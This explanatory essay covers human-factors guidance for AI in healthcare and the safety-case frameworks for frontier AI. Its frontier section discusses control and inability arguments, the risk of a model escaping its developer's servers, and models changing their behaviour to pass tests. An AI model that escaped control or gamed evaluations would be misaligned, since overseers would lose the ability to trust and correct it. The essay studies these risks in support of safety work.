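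The trial also left little room for improvement, because it counted only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of those unaided. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the number of calls to detect a ten-point difference, which was more than the dispatchers could have gained. The trial is good evidence that an accurate model does not guarantee a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one.

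### The argument against substitution

Sujan calls it a "myth" that AI can simply be substituted for a clinician. He objects to asking only whether AI can do a clinician's current task, because the answer does not predict how well the two will work together, as the Copenhagen trial showed.

He also thinks the question leads developers to build the wrong things. When he asked call handlers why cardiac arrests were hard to recognise, they described callers who could not accept how ill a relative was or could not give precise answers. Slurred speech and bad phone reception also made calls harder. A developer who started from these difficulties might build a tool that cleans up the sound and leaves the judgement to the call handler.

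In the white paper, Sujan and his co-authors divided the call into stages so that designers could choose how much to automate at each one. AI might transcribe the conversation, flag possible conditions and suggest a priority, which the call handler could reject. In the long term, a chatbot might question the caller and dispatch the ambulance itself.

The sound-cleaning tool is only a proposal, and it too would need a trial. Replacing a clinician's judgement can also be sensible. The white paper gives the example of an American device that detects diabetic eye disease, so a general practitioner can refer a patient without interpreting the photograph. Sujan's argument is strongest where AI takes over one part of a job and a person still has to do the rest.

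### Eight principles

The white paper grew out of the CIEHF interest group that Sujan leads. He has dated it to 2020, the year the institute set up the group, but the University of York's *Human Factors in the Design and Use of AI in Healthcare* gives September 2021. The later date must be right, because the white paper mentions a training programme that the institute launched in July 2021.

| Principle | What it asks | Clinical example |
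|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Help staff understand what is happening and what may happen next | An anaesthetist sees a change in heart rate, works out the cause and anticipates the response to a drug |
| Workload | Check whether AI adds work as well as removing it | Staff have to type in data that the AI cannot collect itself |
| Automation bias | Guard against uncritical reliance | A radiologist accepts the AI's reading of a scan without looking closely |
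| Explanation and trust | Let users question an output | A doctor asks which change in a patient's data would alter the result |
| Human–AI teaming | Let people and AI keep track of each other's work | AI takes over a task from an overloaded nurse, who needs to know that it has done so |
| Training | Teach the AI's limits and keep existing skills in practice | A call handler still practises recognising the abnormal breathing of cardiac arrest |
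| Relationships between staff and patients | Consider the human contact that a task involves | A nurse comforts a patient while adjusting an infusion |
| Ethical issues | Address fairness, privacy, autonomy and harm | Developers check whether their training data put some patients at a disadvantage |

The white paper's best evidence from actual use comes from Thailand, where Google Health researchers watched clinics use an AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease. The system had been about as accurate as specialists in earlier tests, but an accuracy test on good photographs would have revealed almost none of the problems that arose in the clinics. Poor lighting spoiled some photographs, and the system rejected images that a human could have read. Staff retook photographs several times while patients waited, and some patients got referrals they did not need. Queues built up when the internet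 connection slowed down.

The principles identify what to examine but do not set acceptable levels. For example, the white paper lists ways to measure workload but sets no limit on how much extra work an AI system may create. Sujan and his co-authors said they wanted to start a conversation, not to write a how-to guide. But they asked hospitals to request evidence that a product would work for people in their own setting, and asked regulators to expect good human factors practice.

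### The British standard

The British Standards Institution developed BS 30440, a framework for validating AI products in healthcare, which turned some of these ideas into criteria that an auditor can check. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, the draft covered clinical benefit, performance standards, safe integration into the clinical workplace, ethics and socially equitable results. The draft also linked to the white paper.

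Haider Husain, who chaired the standard's panel, said in the University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare* that work with the AAIP ensured the standard had clauses on human factors. He said these covered subjects including usability, training, explanation, control and over-reliance. York had an interest in publicising this, but Husain was in a position to know, and the link in the draft supports his account. Sujan was also lead author of a 2023 article introducing the standard.

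British Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a developer can sell a product without following BS 30440 if the product meets the legal requirements. A hospital can still require the standard in its purchasing terms, which would give the developer a commercial reason to comply.

### Questions for a sales pitch

Clinicians often first encounter AI through a company that wants to sell it. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) imagined a company offering a hospital a system for detecting when patients are getting worse. The system has regulatory approval and published results, and the company offers a first-year discount. They suggested three changes to the questions clinicians ask.

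Clinicians should ask how AI can help people do better, rather than how it can replace them. Hospitals already have systems that identify many deteriorating patients, but staff do not always step up treatment afterwards. If the delay occurs at that stage, a more accurate alarm may make little difference.

The next change is to assess whether the AI is safe in use, as well as whether the AI itself is safe. Good average results can hide failures in patients with several illnesses or in groups that the training data underrepresent. Performance can also decline as the patient population changes. A CE mark shows that a device meets European regulatory requirements, but not that it will work safely on a particular hospital's wards.

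Finally, clinicians should ask how people and AI can make decisions safely together. NHS guidance requires a human to make the final decision, but that alone is not enough. Doctors who recheck every case lose much of the time the AI was meant to save, and those who trust the AI may be blamed for its mistakes. Habli and colleagues discussed an alternative from radiology in which AI decides the cases it can judge with high certainty, without anyone rechecking them, and leaves the rest to clinicians. They accepted this substitution of AI for clinicians as long as the AI's role stays within what developers can show to be safe.

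### Whether anyone uses the guidance

There is little evidence that the white paper has been used. The CIEHF counted around 2,500 page visits and downloads in its first year, which shows some interest but not whether any developer changed a design. The clauses in BS 30440 are a more substantial result. Showing that they protect patients would require comparing products or hospitals that follow the standard with those that do not.

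Hospitals still have few AI-based infusion pumps to which they could apply the guidance. *Current status and future outlook of artificial intelligence and automation*, a review of intravenous systems, found that most AI-based systems were still prototypes or experiments with limited clinical validation. Very few could exchange data with a hospital's other systems.

Even ordinary smart pumps are often not connected to electronic health records. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) reported in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* that only 9 to 15 per cent of US hospitals had made this link. Without it, an AI pump could miss a drug that a nurse had correctly recorded. Sujan and his co-authors described a similar problem in 2019.

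## Safety cases for AI beyond healthcare

In 2024 researchers began to write in detail about safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Two of the most influential papers cite a review of safety cases in six UK industries, which Sujan, Habli and three co-authors had written to find out whether hospitals should use them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites the review in its introduction for the fact that six UK industries use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, cites it for the method's use in other industries and for the point that spelling out an argument can expose flaws in it. The review is also one of several sources for that paper's comparison of safety cases with detailed rules. Alongside the review, the paper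 cites the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, which reports on the same study of six industries, so the two references are not independent evidence.

Neither introduction mentions the review's cautious conclusion, in which Sujan and his co-authors doubted that hospitals could prove themselves acceptably safe, partly because healthcare had no shared idea of acceptable risk. In this respect, frontier AI in 2024 was closer to healthcare than to nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues noted that frontier AI had no established method for writing safety cases, no agreed standard for an adequate one and too few qualified reviewers. They also acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though they cited a later paper by Habli for this.

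One of their suggestions resembles the 2016 advice to hospitals. Developers might at first submit safety cases to a regulator with no power to penalise them or restrict a release. The regulator would gain experience and could take on stronger powers if the models turned out to pose serious risks.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first defines the system, including the staff and software that monitor it, and the setting in which it will operate. It then lists unacceptable outcomes, such as the model escaping from the company's servers. Finally, it argues that neither the separate parts of the system nor their interactions are likely to produce these outcomes.

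The four kinds of argument resemble different reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond:

| Argument | The developer's claim | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | The AI could not cause one under the existing restrictions | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
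| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the AI safe | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond |

In an inability argument, a developer argues that a model is not capable of causing a particular harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers cannot safely ask the model to do this, so they can give it a harmless substitute, such as a set of questions about the subject, and train it on human demonstrations to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the developer has some evidence that it could not help with the real task. The developer also has to show that the testers were about as good as a determined criminal at thinking of ways to misuse the model.

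This argument stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected that AI able to automate half the cognitive tasks in a major economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They rated sixteen example arguments, and none scored full marks for practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems. Buhl and colleagues also expected developers to need other arguments eventually, but in 2024 they knew of no well-established methods for supporting those arguments.

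The two papers also show that the level of acceptable risk was unsettled. Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during deployment as a possible limit. Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both figures are illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

### The BIG Argument

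The York group proposed its own framework in March 2025. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) takes a whole-system approach to both narrow AI and frontier models. Sujan co-wrote it with Habli, Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Philippa Ryan, Yan Jia and John McDermid.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and acknowledges trade-offs between them. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, so it depends on the context and must meet a higher standard where the risk is greater.

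In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, McDermid described the framework as a way to consolidate earlier York methods, including SACE and AMLAS. Engineers use SACE to build a safety case for an autonomous system in its surroundings, and AMLAS to build one for its machine-learning component. York researchers had also developed a way to argue that using an AI system is ethically acceptable.

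The announcement mentions grocery delivery in urban environments. For a delivery robot, the top claim might be that its use on certain streets is acceptable. One claim beneath it would be that the robot is safe around pedestrians there, even in conditions its designers did not plan for. That would depend on narrower claims about the machine learning, such as that it detects a child stepping off the kerb in time for the robot to stop. Training records and road tests could provide evidence for the detection claim, but they would not establish whether the robot blocks the pavement and forces wheelchair users into the road.

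Frontier models make the lower part of such an argument harder because they have no single task from which engineers can derive requirements. Habli and his co-authors therefore focus particularly on hazardous behaviour that emerges from a model's advanced capabilities, and on the open settings in which companies deploy it. A test showing that a model cannot help build a weapon would support one claim about the model, but the developer would still have to make an argument about the people and organisations that use it.

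"World-first" is York's own description. A framework of this kind sets out what developers should argue but does not supply the evidence. The hospital teams in Liberati's study struggled to argue for the safety of a single care pathway. A safety case that also covers ethics and a general-purpose model would need far more specialist time.

### Deployment and design

Habli returned to frontier AI with two other York researchers, but without Sujan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The three argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. They think this matters partly because the International AI Safety Report and an international research agenda use the papers by Clymer and Buhl to define safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute has also built templates on Clymer's categories.

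Feakins and colleagues' main objection is that frontier developers start too late, mostly examining a finished model and arguing that it is safe because they cannot find a problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing this. They argue that a safety case for AI should start much earlier and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover questions such as whether to change the training so that the model learns less about biological weapons, or whether a new design would make its reasoning harder to inspect.

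They also argue that the success of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is no reason to use them for AI if frontier AI researchers do not adopt the techniques used in those industries. This is a fair point, though Habli's own 2016 review with Sujan had shown that the precedent was never very strong.

Frontier AI researchers can answer part of the criticism by citing Buhl's paper, which advised developers to start the safety case when they plan a training run, use a draft of it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and keep updating the case after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment, but mentioned that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

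AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about how their design decisions affect the finished system. For example, a developer who carefully removed dangerous material from the training data would still have to test whether the model had learned it some other way. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in 2024 that frontier AI lacked established theory and practice, so readers should not expect the institute's early sketches of safety cases to give high confidence.

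But Buhl and colleagues recognised that this reply also has a limit. Models may change their behaviour to pass a test, and developers would then need evidence from the training process or from inside the model. This is close to the position of Feakins and colleagues. It is still disputed how much developers can learn from training decisions before they understand how those decisions shape a model.

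#### Greenblatt's doubt

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, separately objects that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects", meaning it would harm researchers' reasoning. He would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which developers gather throughout the work.

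That addresses the complaint about evidence better than the complaint about reasoning. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may read the evidence too favourably, no matter how early its collection began. Critics of safety cases in other industries had made much the same point about confirmation bias.

As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against the AI, and that evaluators consider both sides before deciding. They took the idea from Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. This history is a reason for caution, but well-funded outside critics might still help someone decide whether to release a model.

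### People around the machine

Before the BIG Argument, the AAIP had supported 22 demonstrator projects on AI, robots and autonomous systems. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) examines whether the project teams had studied how the technology would fit in with people and their work. Seven projects were in health and social care, four in the car industry and three in shipping. The others covered manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, agriculture and quarrying.

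Preston and colleagues identified the human-centred methods each team had used, and judged with hindsight where such methods could have helped. They found that teams used the term "human-centred" loosely. One team built a neural network to predict how a driver would take back control of an automated car, and called its framework human-centred. The reviewers disagreed, because the team had focused on the driver and the AI without using the wider approach the reviewers had in mind.

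Consulting the people affected was among the most common methods. For example, a team developing an assisted-living robot surveyed medical staff, carers and potential users. A team working on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had considered the whole farm as a working system. If it had not, it could have missed hazards from interactions between the robot and the pickers.

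Preston and colleagues reported that only one project, Sujan's with the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method to understand the wider work environment. Sujan's team used SEIPS, a model that covers people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and outside influences such as regulation.

The count of one looks too low. The infusion-pump project, which was also Sujan's and among the 22, used FRAM to map work across an intensive care unit. The reviewers also mention a team that used FRAM on automated vehicles, but classify this as safety analysis. Their broader finding, that most teams did not take a human-centred approach to safety, does not depend on the exact number.

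It is harder to know what the other teams missed, because the reviewers did not repeat any project with the methods they recommended. Sujan had also led work in the programme he was reviewing. A second team could test the reviewers' judgement by studying the farm before assessing the fruit-picking robot, then comparing its list of hazards with the first team's.

The reviewers planned to use their findings and a wider literature review to set requirements for a human-centred assurance framework. They would then develop the framework through activities such as focus groups and make it fit with AMLAS and SACE. Sujan also worked with Kaya and others on a 2025 study that used language models to carry out safety analyses.

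### Risks that nobody can yet describe

In his 2024 interview with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Sujan expressed views on the risks of AI that have implications for frontier safety cases, although he did not discuss such cases himself.

Sujan's concern about organisational readiness also applies to frontier models, because the company that writes the safety case is often not the organisation that uses the model. A bank or hospital that buys access has to check whether the developer's assumptions hold for its own staff and customers. Some NHS hospitals neglected a simpler version of this check when they introduced health software.

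His doubts about using traditional risk assessment for societal and existential risks go further. Clymer's method, too, starts by defining the system and its setting, which is feasible for a model about to be released but not for one that may exist in ten years. Clymer and colleagues account for change by limiting each safety case to a fixed period, after which evaluators reassess the system. They also want auditors to monitor the system and withdraw approval if the argument fails.

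Sujan proposes seeking assurance that institutions can adapt, along with more responsive regulation. This makes sense for harms that build up gradually, such as the loss of a professional skill, but it offers much less protection if the first clear sign of trouble is a catastrophe.

Buhl and colleagues leave safety objectives mainly to regulators or developers, and list public input among several ways to justify limits on a model's capabilities. Sujan would give lay people a larger role, and expects both assurance and regulation to rely on a broad public discussion of risk. Most people cannot check a risk estimate of one in ten million, but they can have a view on whether a model's benefits justify that risk, and engineers cannot settle that question through their training. Sujan did not explain how to organise this discussion, or what would happen if the public and a developer disagreed.
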